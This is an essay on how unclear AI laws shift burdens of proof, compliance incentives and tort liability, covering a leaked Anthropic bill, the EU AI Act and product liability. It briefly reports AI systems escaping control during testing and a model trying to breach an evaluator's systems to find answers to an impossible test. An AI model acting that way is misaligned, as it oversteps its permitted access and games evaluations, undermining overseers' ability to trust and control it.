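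*Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the test for blocking a model. The risk must be foreseeable and imminent. It must involve more than $1 billion in damage, or death or serious injury to more than 50 people, and come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escapes its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to petition a federal court and prove its case, and no other agency could suspend a model.

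Under the draft bill described in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026), the court would decide every question "without deference" to the department or to the independent evaluators. The department would lose the deference federal judges normally give to an agency's findings of fact. The court would also have to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode objected that the draft did not tell the court to consider the harm of leaving the model available.

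In the nerve agent example, the department would lose after 3,000 clean tests and might lose even after two failures. The failures would suggest that the model exceeds a limit, but they would not show that an attack was imminent. Dangerous knowledge creates a lasting risk, and by the time an attack is known to be imminent, it may be too late for blocking the model to help. Courts would also have to decide how soon "imminent" is, so the government would carry the doubt about the rule as well as the facts.

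A serious argument for the draft is that a government able to block a model on suspicion could also use that power against a company it disliked. Hashim attributes the bill to Anthropic's experience of being targeted by a "capricious executive branch". That risk is a reason to let a court review the decision, but review does not require such a high burden. A court could ask, as in Pfizer's case, whether the authorities had a sound risk assessment and had avoided manifest error. An official with a grudge and no evidence would fail that test, while one with incomplete evidence of a severe danger could pass it.

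Hashim also compares the draft with the FRONTIER Act, a bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July. Both would require outside evaluators, but Anthropic's draft would let evaluators certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, expects these evaluators to compete by offering the least demanding audit at the lowest price. This matters for the burden of proof because a court without good evaluations will have little evidence except the developer's own tests. Hashim does credit the draft with better provisions than the FRONTIER Act on company security, containment failures and automated AI research.

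After the criticism, Anthropic promised to rewrite the part of the bill that overrides state laws. Anthony Cimino, its head of federal affairs, said that the draft did not include everything the company wanted and that some ideas for slowing development were too new to put into legal language (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*).

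In his 30 November essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators stationed inside the laboratories, and government power to block risky training. He also suggested that a developer with a much stronger model should wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one. He opposes a general pause.

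The waiting period handles doubt differently from the leaked bill. Nobody has to prove that the model is dangerous or safe. The developer bears the doubt for a fixed time, then may go ahead unless someone has found a problem. Similarly, under the old American rule on medicines, an application took effect unless the FDA objected in time. That rule stopped thalidomide's approval only because the FDA reviewer Frances Kelsey could keep restarting the review period. A 90-day wait would be much weaker if evaluators could not extend it when their tests were inconclusive.

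The power to block training applies earlier than the power in the bill, which covered release and use. This makes some sense after the summer's escapes during testing. But evidence is scarcest during training, before the finished model exists. If legislators kept requiring an imminent catastrophe for this power, the government could almost never use it.

### Does precaution forbid everything?

The law professor Cass Sunstein has made the best-known objection to the precautionary principle, which is that its strong form forbids every option, including doing nothing. If a regulator blocks a new drug because it might harm patients, other patients may die for lack of it. If a country gives up nuclear power as too risky, it may burn more coal. Since every option carries risks, a principle that prohibits uncertain risks cannot guide anyone. Sunstein argues that people think it can because they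 notice some risks and overlook others, typically giving more weight to the risks of new technologies than to familiar ones.

The objection applies to AI, since withholding a model might delay a medical discovery or leave companies without a tool for finding flaws in their software before attackers do. These unproven benefits are as uncertain as unproven dangers, so it would be inconsistent to require proof of the benefits but not of the dangers.

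Some defenders reply by limiting the principle to catastrophes. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner argued in 2006 that extreme caution is reasonable when people cannot assign reliable probabilities to the outcomes, the risky option could lead to an outcome they find unacceptable, and they care relatively little about what they would gain beyond the safe option. Sunstein himself accepts a similar principle against catastrophic harm. For AI, Gardiner's last condition is the hardest to satisfy, because people who hope for cures care a great deal about the gains. The argument works better for delaying a model by a few months than for abandoning it, since a delay gives up much less.

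Another answer depends on whether the decision can be reversed. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed in 1974 that it can be worth postponing an irreversible decision even when going ahead looks worthwhile on average, because more information may arrive in the meantime. As an invented example, suppose a developer is considering publishing a model's weights, which it could never take back. There is a 95% chance that the model is safe and brings a benefit of 100, and a 5% chance that it is dangerous and causes a loss of 1,000. Publishing now is worth 95 − 50 = 45 on average. Suppose also that waiting three months causes a loss of 5 but reveals whether the model is dangerous. The developer would then publish only a safe model, so waiting is worth 95 − 5 = 90 on average, twice as much.

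Waiting is worthwhile here only because the developer learns something. If the developer learned nothing from three months of tests, waiting would be worth 45 − 5 = 40, slightly less than publishing at once. METR's finding that some abilities are getting harder to measure therefore weakens the case for a short pause. A waiting period of 60 to 90 days is worth much more if evaluators spend it inside the laboratory with full access than if everybody simply waits.

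The way a company releases its model also changes the result. If the developer keeps the weights and offers the model through its own servers, it can withdraw the model when trouble appears, after a loss of only 50. The release is then worth 95 − 2.5 = 92.5 on average, a little more than waiting. This version of precaution therefore does not forbid every option, and it supports a heavier burden of proof for a developer that wants to publish weights than for one that can still withdraw its model. Samwald and colleagues list a staged release among the possible safeguards, starting with vetted users and holding back the weights. But withdrawing a model does not undo harm already done, so for an attack that needs a single good answer, a release through the developer's own servers may be nearly as irreversible as publishing the weights.

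## What do unclear rules do to safety and innovation?

Most companies never go to court over the meaning of a rule. They guess what it requires and decide how much to spend on precautions, so unclear wording affects safety mainly through decisions that no judge reviews. Companies often complain that vague laws make them too cautious, while safety advocates worry that such laws let companies do too little. In economic theory, either can happen, depending on how much doubt there is and how the penalty works.

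### Too careful or not careful enough

Calfee and Craswell (1985), in *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards*, analyzed a company that must choose its precautions before it learns where a court will set the legal standard. The company might get away with taking less care if the court turns out to be lenient. But every extra precaution also raises its chance of paying nothing, which is a reason to do more than the law requires. This second effect tends to be stronger when the uncertainty is mild, so companies overcomply, but they may undercomply when the uncertainty is wide. A version of the paper appeared in 1986 as *Deterrence and Uncertain Legal Standards*.

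Suppose the fine for breaking a rule is $12 million, the regulator detects every breach, and the company gains nothing from taking care except avoiding the fine. If the company knows the law requires $10 million of spending on safety, it spends $10 million, since that is cheaper than the fine. Now suppose a court is equally likely to set the requirement anywhere from $9 million to $11 million. Spending $10 million would leave a 50% chance of a fine, so the expected cost would be 10 + 6 = $16 million. Spending $11 million removes the risk, so the company spends that instead.

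If the requirement could lie anywhere from 7 to 13, the company would have to spend 13 to be sure of avoiding a fine of 12. Spending 10 costs 16 on average, including the expected fine. The company therefore spends nothing and pays the fine. The average requirement is 10 in all three cases, so the law has become neither stricter nor more lenient. The company overcomplies until the top of the range passes 12, then abruptly stops complying.

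The form of the penalty matters as much as its size. In the example so far, a company that falls short by a dollar pays the same fine as one that spends nothing. A regulator could instead set the fine in proportion to the shortfall. The table shows how much the company would spend, in millions of dollars, under each kind of fine.

| Spending the court may require | Flat fine of 12 | Fine of 1.2 per dollar of shortfall | Fine of 2 per dollar of shortfall |
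|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Anywhere from 9 to 11 | 11 | 9.3 | 10 |
| Anywhere from 7 to 13 | 0 | 8 | 10 |

If the fine is $1.20 for each dollar of shortfall, a company that has already spent nearly 10 saves $1.20 by spending another dollar, but only if the court requires more. That happens about half the time, so the expected saving is only 60 cents and the company stops earlier. A fine of $2 per dollar corrects this exactly. The old advice to divide a penalty by the probability of having to pay it is right for this kind of fine, but Calfee and Craswell found that it can overshoot for other kinds. Doubling the flat fine to 24 would make the company that faces the widest range spend 13 instead of nothing.

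California's SB 53 ties its penalty to the severity of the violation, which makes it more like the fines in the last two columns, but its limit of $1 million per violation probably matters more. In this model, a company skips any precaution that costs more than the penalty it expects, however clearly the law requires it. The AI Act's maximum of 3% of turnover is much more likely to cause overcompliance, at least if companies expect the Commission to use it, which is not certain. *The Impact of Fine Size and Uncertainty on Punishment and Deterrence* (2015), which combines a theoretical model with a laboratory experiment, suggests that when the law is uncertain, higher fines may make people less willing to punish, which weakens deterrence.

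Calfee and Craswell also considered companies that dislike risk, which lean toward overcompliance because they will pay more to avoid a possible penalty. But in their analysis, if the penalty is compensation for the harm, doubt about the rules is most likely to cause undercompliance in very dangerous activities, where the right level of care would cut the risk almost to zero. At that level the company expects to pay little compensation, so it gains little by taking extra care. Catastrophic risks from AI presumably belong in this category.

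### Why large companies ask for clear rules

CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Harmful, Harmless, and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law* (2017) summarizes a paper by Baker and Raskolnikov on targeted enforcement, where a company's chance of facing enforcement rises the further it departs from what the law demands. Under this kind of enforcement, more doubt about the law makes companies worse off. Doubt also makes it more likely that a company has exceeded the requirement by a wide margin, but the company gains nothing from that. Adjusting its precautions slightly recovers only a small part of the loss. This is why large corporations lobby agencies to clarify vague standards, and will even accept less favorable rules if the rules are clear.

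Columbia Law School's *Companies Dislike Uncertainty, Now We Know Why* adds the exception that vague standards benefit companies when they must obtain approval before acting. Presumably this is because a company that asks first can benefit from a favorable answer and has risked nothing yet if the answer is unfavorable. The state frontier AI laws have no approval stage, so in this respect developers are in the position that Baker and Raskolnikov describe as harmful.

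Unclear rules may benefit the public even when they hurt companies. *Differentiation through Legal Uncertainty* argues that legal uncertainty can improve companies' behavior as well as distort it. When everybody knows the standard, companies cluster at it, including those that could cheaply do much more. An uncertain standard gives those companies a reason to go further. Companies may also expect courts to judge them by what is reasonable for a company of their kind, so a developer with a hundred safety researchers would hold itself to a higher standard than a startup would. The paper finds that uncertainty improves incentives for companies with unusually high or low compliance costs and worsens them for those in the middle.

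Frontier developers differ greatly in what they can afford, so the argument may apply to them. But it assumes that companies guess honestly at what the law requires. A well-staffed developer that expects little enforcement could just as easily conclude that the law requires very little.

### The cheapest clarifier

Clear rules also cost money to write. The law professor Louis Kaplow argued in 1992, in Feldman and Lifshitz's summary, that precise rules cost more to create than vague standards but less to interpret and apply. Whether a precise rule is worth the expense therefore depends on how often people will use it. Suppose a regulator would have to spend $3 million to turn a vague duty into a precise test, and the test would cut each company's cost of working out whether it complies from $200,000 to $20,000. The test would pay for itself once 17 companies had used it.

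Only a few companies train frontier models, and they might take some time to reach 17 uses, though a single wrong reading could have serious consequences. Many more companies sell software that screens job applicants or scores borrowers. By Kaplow's reasoning, the case for precise rules is strongest for these high-risk uses, where the EU's standards are late.

A precise test can also go out of date or turn out to measure the wrong thing. *Bathtubs, Boundaries, and Sandboxes* (Deckenbrunnen, Buscemi et al., 2026) argues that nobody can remove all legal uncertainty from the AI Act in advance, and that some of it is necessary. While a requirement is open, developers, auditors and regulators have to negotiate what it means in technical terms, and legislators can learn from the result. The paper accepts legal certainty as the long-term aim but warns against settling questions too early. That warning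 seems right for duties that depend on immature science, such as how to measure a model's autonomy. It doesn't justify leaving open whose computing counts toward a threshold, because experiments won't answer that question.

Kaplow's argument is about whether to clarify a rule, while Ian Ayres and Robert Gertner's 1989 work on how courts fill gaps in contracts is about who should have a reason to do it. They argued that courts should sometimes fill a gap with a term that one party does not want, which they called a *penalty default*, so that this party has to speak up. The usual advice was to supply the term that the parties would have chosen. Their best-known example is *Hadley v. Baxendale* (1854), in which a carrier was late in delivering a mill's broken crankshaft for repair and the mill stood idle. The court held that the carrier did not owe the lost profits because it had no reason to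 foresee them. A customer who stands to lose an unusual amount from a delay therefore has to say so beforehand, and the carrier can then take more care or charge more.

A penalty default differs from *contra proferentem*, which puts the loss on whoever wrote the unclear term. The miller lost because he had information the carrier needed, though he had not written the term.

By the same reasoning, the loss from an unclear AI rule should fall on the *cheapest clarifier*, the party that can remove the doubt at the lowest cost. Suppose a doubt about a rule will cost $10 million if it remains, and the developer could remove it for $1 million or the regulator for $20 million. If the developer bears the loss, it will pay to remove the doubt. If the regulator bears the loss, removing the doubt would cost it more than the loss itself, so the doubt and the full $10 million loss will remain.

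Under the test, the developer bears the burden when the doubt concerns its own words or facts that only it knows. OpenAI could have settled what its framework required for GPT-5.3-Codex by adding a sentence, whereas a regulator would have had to notice the problem from outside, ask, and perhaps sue. The state bears the burden when the doubt concerns a statute's general meaning. Airbnb could not find out for certain whether Alibaba's computing counts toward Airbnb's total, however much it spent on lawyers, but California's legislators could settle the point with a short amendment.

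Some doubts can be resolved only with help from both the developer and the regulator. A developer may find during testing that its model speeds up one step of making a pathogen, and wonder whether this would "materially contribute" to an attack. The developer knows what the model did, but the regulator has to decide what the phrase covers. The developer should bear the doubt until it discloses the result, because otherwise the regulator may never learn of the question. Once the regulator has the facts and has had time to answer, it is the party that can clarify the rule most easily.

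The test has limits. A penalty default works only if a party loses more by staying silent than by disclosing, and a developer that discloses a worrying result may take on an expensive duty. The test also assumes that the party bearing the loss knows the doubt exists. Sometimes neither party can remove the doubt at reasonable expense, and then the test gives no answer.

### Experiments on vague rules

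*Ambiguity induces opportunistic rule breaking and erodes social norms* (Molleman, Nosenzo and Venema, 2023) reports an online experiment with 1,620 Americans. Each participant started with 20 points, worth £1 in total, and lost a point every second until they had moved a circle past a traffic light and over a finish line. The stated rule was to wait for green, which came after 12 seconds, but participants knew that nobody would punish them for going early. When the light went straight from red to green, 58% waited, compared with only 39% when it turned yellow after 9 seconds. The extra rule breakers all went on yellow, which saved them 3 points, or about 15 pence.

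The cost of obeying was the same in both versions, so stricter rules cannot explain the difference. But the participants had little doubt that the rule was to wait for green, so the experiment seems to measure how readily people use an excuse more than how they behave when they honestly do not know what a law means. It also involved individuals playing for pennies, with no regulator.

The researchers also showed some participants what an earlier player had done. Without a yellow light, watching someone go after 9 seconds cut compliance to 39%, as much as ambiguity alone had. Combining the two did not reduce it further. Seeing someone obey raised compliance only from 58% to 64%. In a follow-up with 1,606 other people, ambiguity weakened disapproval of those who bent the rule. If companies behave similarly, one careful developer will do little to make others comply.

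*Are all legal probabilities created equal?* (2009) comes closer to a legal setting. It reports studies in which several hundred students in Israel and the United States read versions of the same hypothetical scenario. The expected penalty was always the same, but in some versions the law was imprecise, while in others the law was clear and the authorities enforced it imperfectly. Students were less likely to comply when the law was imprecise. The company in the toy case would treat the two situations alike, so something besides the expected fine seems to have influenced the students. Vague wording may make people feel less strongly that they are breaking the law.

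Doubt about being caught can have the opposite effect. *Ambiguity and legal compliance* surveyed 1,147 experienced drivers who watched videos of a speeding car. They generally chose to slow down as their chance of being caught became more ambiguous, though the effect was weaker when that chance was already high. So a regulator may do well to make its requirements as clear as possible while keeping its choice of whom to inspect unpredictable.

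Other laboratory experiments have tested the economic theory directly by varying how predictable a legal threshold was. When the threshold was slightly unpredictable, people held back more than they needed to, and when it was more unpredictable, they went too far, as in the toy case.

All these theories assume that a company knows roughly how uncertain a rule is, but even its lawyers may not. *Do Lawyers Know Uncertainty when They See It?* presents a model in which lawyers' estimates of a court's decision vary widely and are strongly related to how each lawyer would personally decide the case. An experiment with 215 law students and four cases largely supported this. A company that consults one confident lawyer may therefore act as if the range were 9 to 11 when it is 7 to 13, or as if there were no doubt. This also weakens the European courts' assumption that legal advice makes an unclear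 rule foreseeable.

Seeing a suggested number, or *anchor*, can also change how people interpret a vague standard. *Anchoring legal standards* found this effect among experienced lawyers as well as students, in fields from negligence to copyright. In AI safety, the developer usually publishes the first number. If a company announces a limit of 50% on a test of honesty, as xAI did, that limit may influence what a regulator later thinks reasonable, even if the regulator never accepts it.

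### What companies report

The most detailed evidence on the AI Act comes from *“Simplifying” European AI Regulation* (Hacker, Kilian and Costas, 2025), which draws on 15 interviews from September and October 2025 and a workshop with 15 participants, from companies such as SAP and BMW as well as small firms and civil society groups. The Bertelsmann Stiftung, a German foundation, paid for the study, and the German AI Association, an industry body, supported it. The researchers chose participants for variety, so the interviews can show how companies respond to the Act but not how common each response is.

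Some companies said they avoided high-risk AI even when they lost business by doing so. Their customers hesitated too. One interviewee said a customer might want a machine that stops when its camera detects a certain expression on a worker's face, but not know whether the EU allows it. Another firm, Empion, reported strong hesitation among users but said it was not losing deals over the Act. One supplier had begun to see tenders that required its product to meet "all legal requirements that may apply", now and in the future.

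Others did less than the Act requires. In a pattern the researchers call "calculated non-compliance", companies put off full compliance until there were authorities to enforce it. An engineering company described a choice between exceeding the requirements, waiting, and doing enough of the basics that penalties "can't be too severe". It disapproved of that reasoning. Some companies also described their products using distinctions the Act does not recognize, to seem less exposed to it. Empion's head of research complained that firms that took the law seriously were at a disadvantage because others ignored it.

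A small group of interviewees described both overcompliance and undercompliance under the same law, roughly as one would expect from the theory. Vagueness was not the only cause, since no authority was enforcing most of the rules at the time, and a company that expects no inspection has little reason to comply even with a clear rule.

Survey results are less alarming. In Deloitte's *AI Act Survey 2024* (2024), 39% of companies expected the Act to give them more legal certainty, about 35% disagreed, and a quarter saw little difference. Almost half had not yet seriously engaged with the Act. The law firm Arthur Cox found in June 2025 that 25% of Irish companies were unclear about their obligations, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *Many firms ‘unclear on AI obligations’* (2025). But 97% were already using AI, so uncertainty had not kept many of them from adopting it. Deloitte and Arthur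 Cox both sell advice on such laws, so they have some interest in finding that companies need it.

*From Obligation to Specification* (2026) surveyed 15 people about their organizations' readiness for the AI Act. Twelve named legal and liability risks as a main concern about non-compliance. Yet seven reported that complying with rules such as the Act and data protection law took less than ten hours a month. With so few respondents, the results could easily have come out differently.

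Euronews (2026) reports that 7.5% of EU companies with 50 to 249 employees and 8.1% of larger ones named unclear legal consequences as a barrier to using AI. Slightly more named data protection. These shares are small for a problem so prominent in arguments about European competitiveness. However, the question concerned companies that use AI tools, so the results provide little evidence about developers, who have heavier duties. They also exclude companies that were never founded.

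### Unclear or just strict?

When a company complains about regulation, it may mean that a rule is vague, that it demands too much, or that it duplicates another law. The interviews contain all three complaints. N26, a bank, said that the Act's conformity assessment overlapped by about 90% with banking requirements it already met. Even a perfectly clear Act would not remove that overlap. None of the surveys included a question comparing a vague duty with a clear one that costs the same to follow.

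Two formal models of AI regulation assume that companies know what the rule requires, so they do not show how unclear rules affect safety or innovation. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) models a company that builds a general-purpose model and others that adapt it to special uses. The regulator announces a minimum level of safety before anyone invests. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) also treats regulation as a known minimum. It finds that requiring more safety investment from the provider of the original model is beneficial when the increase is moderate and the downstream firms are also investing in safety. Requirements on the downstream products can raise or lower the industry's profits. These results concern how strict a rule should be and whom it should bind, and a vague version of the same rule might have quite different effects.

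The traffic light experiment and the student studies isolate vagueness, but not among companies. A field test would need a rule that became clearer without becoming stricter. The Commission's guidelines on fine-tuning come fairly close, since they gave a numerical answer to a question the Act had left open. A researcher could measure how often European companies fine-tuned large models before and after the guidelines, and compare them with companies in California, where the question is still open. But the one-third threshold may have been more lenient than companies had feared, which would make it hard to separate the effects of clarity and leniency. The postponement of the high-risk duties would be even harder to study, because it both relaxed the law and allowed more time for clarification.

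### The case for innovation

The argument that vague rules hold back innovation is most convincing for small firms, because interpreting a law costs them almost as much as it costs large ones. A €100,000 legal opinion takes 10% of the revenue of a startup earning €1 million, but 0.001% of the revenue of a company earning €10 billion. A legal technology firm interviewed by Hacker and colleagues said that smaller organizations find it harder to stay compliant and may avoid AI for that reason. Another interviewee thought that a startup making a high-risk medical product had to hire a regulatory officer on its first day. Customers may also favor large suppliers because they assume that their products are more likely to comply. Vague rules can therefore protect the biggest companies from competition.

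Small firms may not know that they have a compliance problem. In June 2025, the Dutch Chamber of Commerce (KVK) surveyed 651 entrepreneurs and found that they were largely unfamiliar with the AI Act (*SMEs are aware of the possible impact, but do not act*, 2025). Penalizing such a firm for not asking about an unclear rule would not prompt it to ask, so the cheapest-clarifier test should rarely place the burden on it. *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers* (2026) describes online tools for firms without legal expertise. These may help a firm find the duties that apply to it, but they can hardly settle what level of accuracy is "appropriate" when the Commission and the standards bodies have not.

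This argument is much weaker against the state frontier laws, since most of their duties fall on large developers that can afford lawyers. For them, the relevant harm is delay or withdrawal. The study of compliance checkers gives the example of Meta, which declined to release an advanced model in the EU and cited regulatory uncertainty. Meta's dispute with regulators at the time was largely about training on Europeans' personal data, so the example is weak evidence about AI safety rules.

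There is also some evidence that regulation helps safety before its meaning is settled. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026), a review of empirical studies, found that employees who work on responsible AI often cite existing and expected laws to persuade their companies to invest in it. They used the AI Act this way while it was still in preparation. The argument worked especially well in organizations that already had legal and compliance departments. A vague duty may help these employees more than a precise one, because managers cannot be sure that doing the minimum is enough.

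But spending more on compliance doesn't always improve safety. The toy case treats care as a single quantity, whereas a real company can write more documents without testing its models any better. The sociologist Lauren Edelman argued in 1992 that American employers had responded to vague civil rights laws by setting up equal-opportunity offices and grievance procedures, which made them look compliant whether or not they treated people more fairly. In later work she found that judges had come to accept such structures as evidence of compliance, so employers had in effect helped decide what the law meant. AI developers could do the same with safety frameworks and risk reports, especially because regulators depend on developers for most of the evidence.

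Large companies have the staff to develop and defend a convenient interpretation of a vague rule, while a small firm under the same rule may drop the product. The rule can therefore reduce safety at some companies and innovation at others. Evidence from employment law and the interviews under the AI Act gives some reason to expect this pattern, but employment law differs from AI safety in many ways, and the interviews are too few to show that it is already happening on a large scale.

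If vagueness is really the problem, the remedy is a clearer rule that is just as strict. Hacker and colleagues take this view and treat simplification as clarifying rules, not deregulating. Civil society groups they interviewed suspected that some companies wanted something other than clarity. Michael Kolain, of a German digital rights center, responded to the claim that regulation stifles innovation by asking, "what kind of innovation, and for whom?" On Baker and Raskolnikov's account, large companies should accept a somewhat stricter rule in exchange for a clear one. The EU's Code of Practice offered roughly that exchange. Google, OpenAI and others signed the whole Code, while Meta refused.

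## Who pays when someone is hurt?

When a developer breaks a safety law, any fine goes to the state. An injured person has to claim separately under *tort law*, the part of the law that makes people pay for harm they cause. If the safety law was unclear, the developer and the injured person may each have had good reason to read it in their own favor.

Suppose a law requires companies to test medication assistants, chatbots that answer patients' questions about their doses, under "realistic conditions". One developer takes this to mean the questions that most customers ask, and tests its product with fluent speakers of the local language. The phrase could equally cover customers who speak the language badly. One such customer, who takes a blood thinner, asks whether he has missed a dose. The assistant misunderstands him and recommends a second dose. He bleeds internally, and the treatment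 and lost pay cost him $40,000.

The developer acted in good faith on a plausible reading of the rule, and the patient had no say in the wording or the tests. If the patient's claim fails because the wording was unclear, he bears the burden of the unclear rule.

### When breaking a rule proves negligence

In the United States, the patient would probably sue for negligence. He would have to show that the developer failed to take reasonable care and that this caused his injury. A safety statute can help him prove the first point. Under section 14 of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts* (2010), an influential summary of case law by the American Law Institute, a company is negligent if, without an excuse, it breaks a statute designed to prevent that type of accident and to protect people like the victim. Lawyers call this *negligence per se*.

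A law on testing medication assistants clearly aims to protect patients from bad advice. If the court decides that "realistic conditions" include customers who speak the language badly, a developer that didn't test for them has broken the law. The patient then doesn't have to prove anything more to show that the developer was careless, unless the developer has an excuse.

Section 15 lists five excuses, and two of them could apply when a law is unclear. One covers a company that used reasonable care in trying to comply. The other covers a violation due to "the confusing way in which the requirements of the statute are presented". It is somewhat unclear whether this second excuse includes vague drafting. The developer would argue that it does. The patient could reply that it covers only confusing presentation, such as a badly placed road sign, and not a broad term in a plainly published law.

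The reasonable-care excuse probably matters more. A developer that noticed both readings would have a good claim to it if it asked the regulator and had no answer by the release date, but not if it quietly chose the cheaper tests. So asking helps a company in tort law, whereas under the D.C. Circuit's test for fair notice, a company that asks can lose its defense if the answer is unwelcome.

In California, the violation creates a presumption of negligence. According to the notes to *CACI No. 420. Negligence per se*, one of the state's standard jury instructions, a company can rebut the presumption by showing that it did what could reasonably be expected of a prudent person "who desired to comply with the law". But a judge may let the jury consider an excuse only in special circumstances, so ordinary doubt about what a word means might not be enough.

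When an excuse succeeds, the patient loses his shortcut to proving negligence because legislators wrote an unclear phrase, though he can still try to prove it in the ordinary way. *Accommodating Legal Ignorance* describes a compromise in other areas of law. When excusing a reasonably ignorant person would be unfair to the victim, courts limit the victim's remedies instead of denying them. Here, the patient might recover his $40,000 but no punitive damages.

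Negligence per se will rarely help victims who rely on the state frontier AI laws. SB 53 is aimed at catastrophes that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, so one patient's bleeding is probably not the type of accident it addresses. Victims must also show that the breach caused the harm, and a company's failure to publish a document seldom injures anyone directly. They would have to argue that writing the missing framework would have led the company to run a test that would have exposed the danger.

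In *Tort Law in the Age of Statutes*, Geistfeld (2014) notes that many scholars consider the doctrines connecting statutes to tort claims confused, and he blames a mistaken focus on the statute's purpose. Under SB 53, for example, a victim's case might depend on whether a judge decided that the law's purpose was to prevent catastrophes or merely to inform the public about them.

### Obeying the rule is not a complete defense

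A developer can still lose even if the court accepts its narrower reading and finds that it complied with the law. Under section 16, compliance is evidence of reasonable care but does not rule out negligence, so the jury may decide that a careful company would have done more than the statute required. However, the developer is not negligent for omitting a precaution that would itself have broken a statute.

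American courts have taken roughly this view since the nineteenth century. In *Grand Trunk Railway v. Ives* (1892), a train killed a man at a crossing in Detroit. No statute required the railway to post a flagman there, but the Supreme Court let the jury consider whether a careful railway would have posted one anyway.

The patient would therefore have a good argument that any company selling a medication assistant to the public should expect some customers to write badly, whatever the statute says about testing. The developer would reply that it followed the law and did as much testing as its competitors. The jury would be judging how careful the developer was, so it could decide the case without settling what "realistic" means.

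### Can a company blame the AI?

The developer might also argue that the assistant produced the harmful advice by itself and that no employee chose it, but California law bars this defense. *Civil Code section 1714.46*, enacted as AB 316, prohibits defendants who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly caused harm from arguing that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". The rule took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Baker Botts, which calls the prohibition "narrow but targeted". A California Senate Judiciary Committee analysis lists a federation of labor unions among the bill's supporters, and the trade group TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce as opponents.

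AB 316 leaves the other defenses available, including arguments about causation and foreseeability. The developer could still argue that nobody could have predicted this misunderstanding, or that the patient's illness caused the bleeding. But it can no longer argue that an autonomous machine breaks the connection between the company and the injury.

Foreseeability will be the harder question when AI agents act in ways nobody intended. *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that OpenAI is being sued over its agents' attacks and that Anthropic has warned that liability for autonomous AI is an open legal question. However, each incident makes the next one easier to foresee. According to *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* (Porcaro, 2026), the UK's AI Security Institute reported in July 2026 that a model had tried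 to breach the institute's own systems to find the answers to an impossible test. A developer that loses control of a similar model in 2027 will struggle to argue that it could not have foreseen this.

### Liability without fault in Europe

*Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), the revised Product Liability Directive, makes manufacturers pay for damage from defective products even if they were careful. It covers software, including AI systems used over the internet, and treats an AI developer as a manufacturer. A company that substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control also counts as a manufacturer.

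The directive applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, while the 1985 directive it replaces continues to govern products that arrived before that date. Read literally, neither covers a product that arrived on that date.

The patient would have to prove that the assistant was defective and that the defect caused him damage, but not that anyone was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. People can surely expect a medication assistant not to recommend a double dose of blood thinner because of a grammatical mistake.

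Most of the evidence would be on the developer's servers. If the patient presents enough facts to make his claim plausible, such as the chat record and his hospital notes, the court must order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, but only as far as is necessary and proportionate. The developer may have to compile new documents from its data and present them in an understandable form. The court can protect trade secrets, for example by restricting who may read the files.

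The directive then makes defect and causation easier to prove. A court must presume a defect if the developer fails to disclose relevant evidence, if the product breaks a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred, or if an obvious malfunction during ordinary use caused the damage. It must presume causation if the product is defective and the damage is typical of such a defect.

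A further presumption applies when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult even after disclosure. The claimant then has to show only that a defect or the causal link is *likely*. He must explain why proof is so difficult, but he does not have to prove the difficulty or describe how the AI system works. Suppose doctors put the chance that the second dose caused the bleeding at 70%. A court that normally demands near-certainty would reject the claim, but under this presumption the patient would win unless the developer rebutted it.

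A developer can rebut every presumption, and the legislators wrote that they wanted to avoid reversing the burden of proof. A developer also escapes liability if the defect resulted from complying with legal requirements, which would not help in the patient's case because no law prevented broader testing. Another defense applies if the most advanced knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect, but a few customers with poor grammar would have revealed this one. Member states may also remove that defense.

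The table compares the patient's position under each reading of the unclear rule.

| Meaning the court gives "realistic conditions" | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Typical customers only, so the developer complied | He must prove that a careful developer would have tested more | He must prove a defect, with help from the presumptions if proof is too difficult |
| All foreseeable customers, so the developer broke the rule | The breach proves negligence unless the court excuses it | The court presumes a defect, and good faith is no excuse |

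The injured person must prove causation in all four cases, though a presumption may help him in Europe. The rule's meaning matters less to him there, because the developer's good faith is irrelevant and the product may be defective even if the testing was lawful. In the United States, his best route depends on how a judge reads one phrase, and then on whether the developer's mistake is found excusable.

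The European advantage is narrower for systems that the AI Act classes as high-risk. The Act's duties would probably count as mandatory safety requirements, but legislators postponed them, so victims cannot rely on a breach until December 2027 at the earliest. After that, they may have to argue about how much accuracy is "appropriate".

The directive also excludes many kinds of harm. It compensates only natural persons, and only for death, personal injury (including medically recognized psychological damage), damage to property that is not exclusively for professional use, and loss of non-professional data. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) points out that it does not cover purely financial loss, so if an AI agent wastes a customer's savings, the customer gets nothing under the directive. Privacy violations and discrimination do not trigger liability by themselves either.

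### 26,000 Dutch families

The Dutch Tax and Customs Administration used an algorithm to score childcare benefit claims for fraud risk. According to Just Security's *The Handover of AI Standard-Setting*, the agency wrongly accused about 26,000 families and disproportionately targeted parents with immigrant backgrounds. No published standard set an acceptable error rate or defined adequate human review, so nothing outside the agency forced a correction before the harm had accumulated.

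Even a crude standard could have helped. Suppose the agency had been required to stop if more than 5% of its accusations were wrong, and 30% actually were. An error rate at the limit would produce about 5 mistakes in every 100 accusations. An auditor who checked 100 at random would have expected to find about 30, whereas each family could see only its own case.

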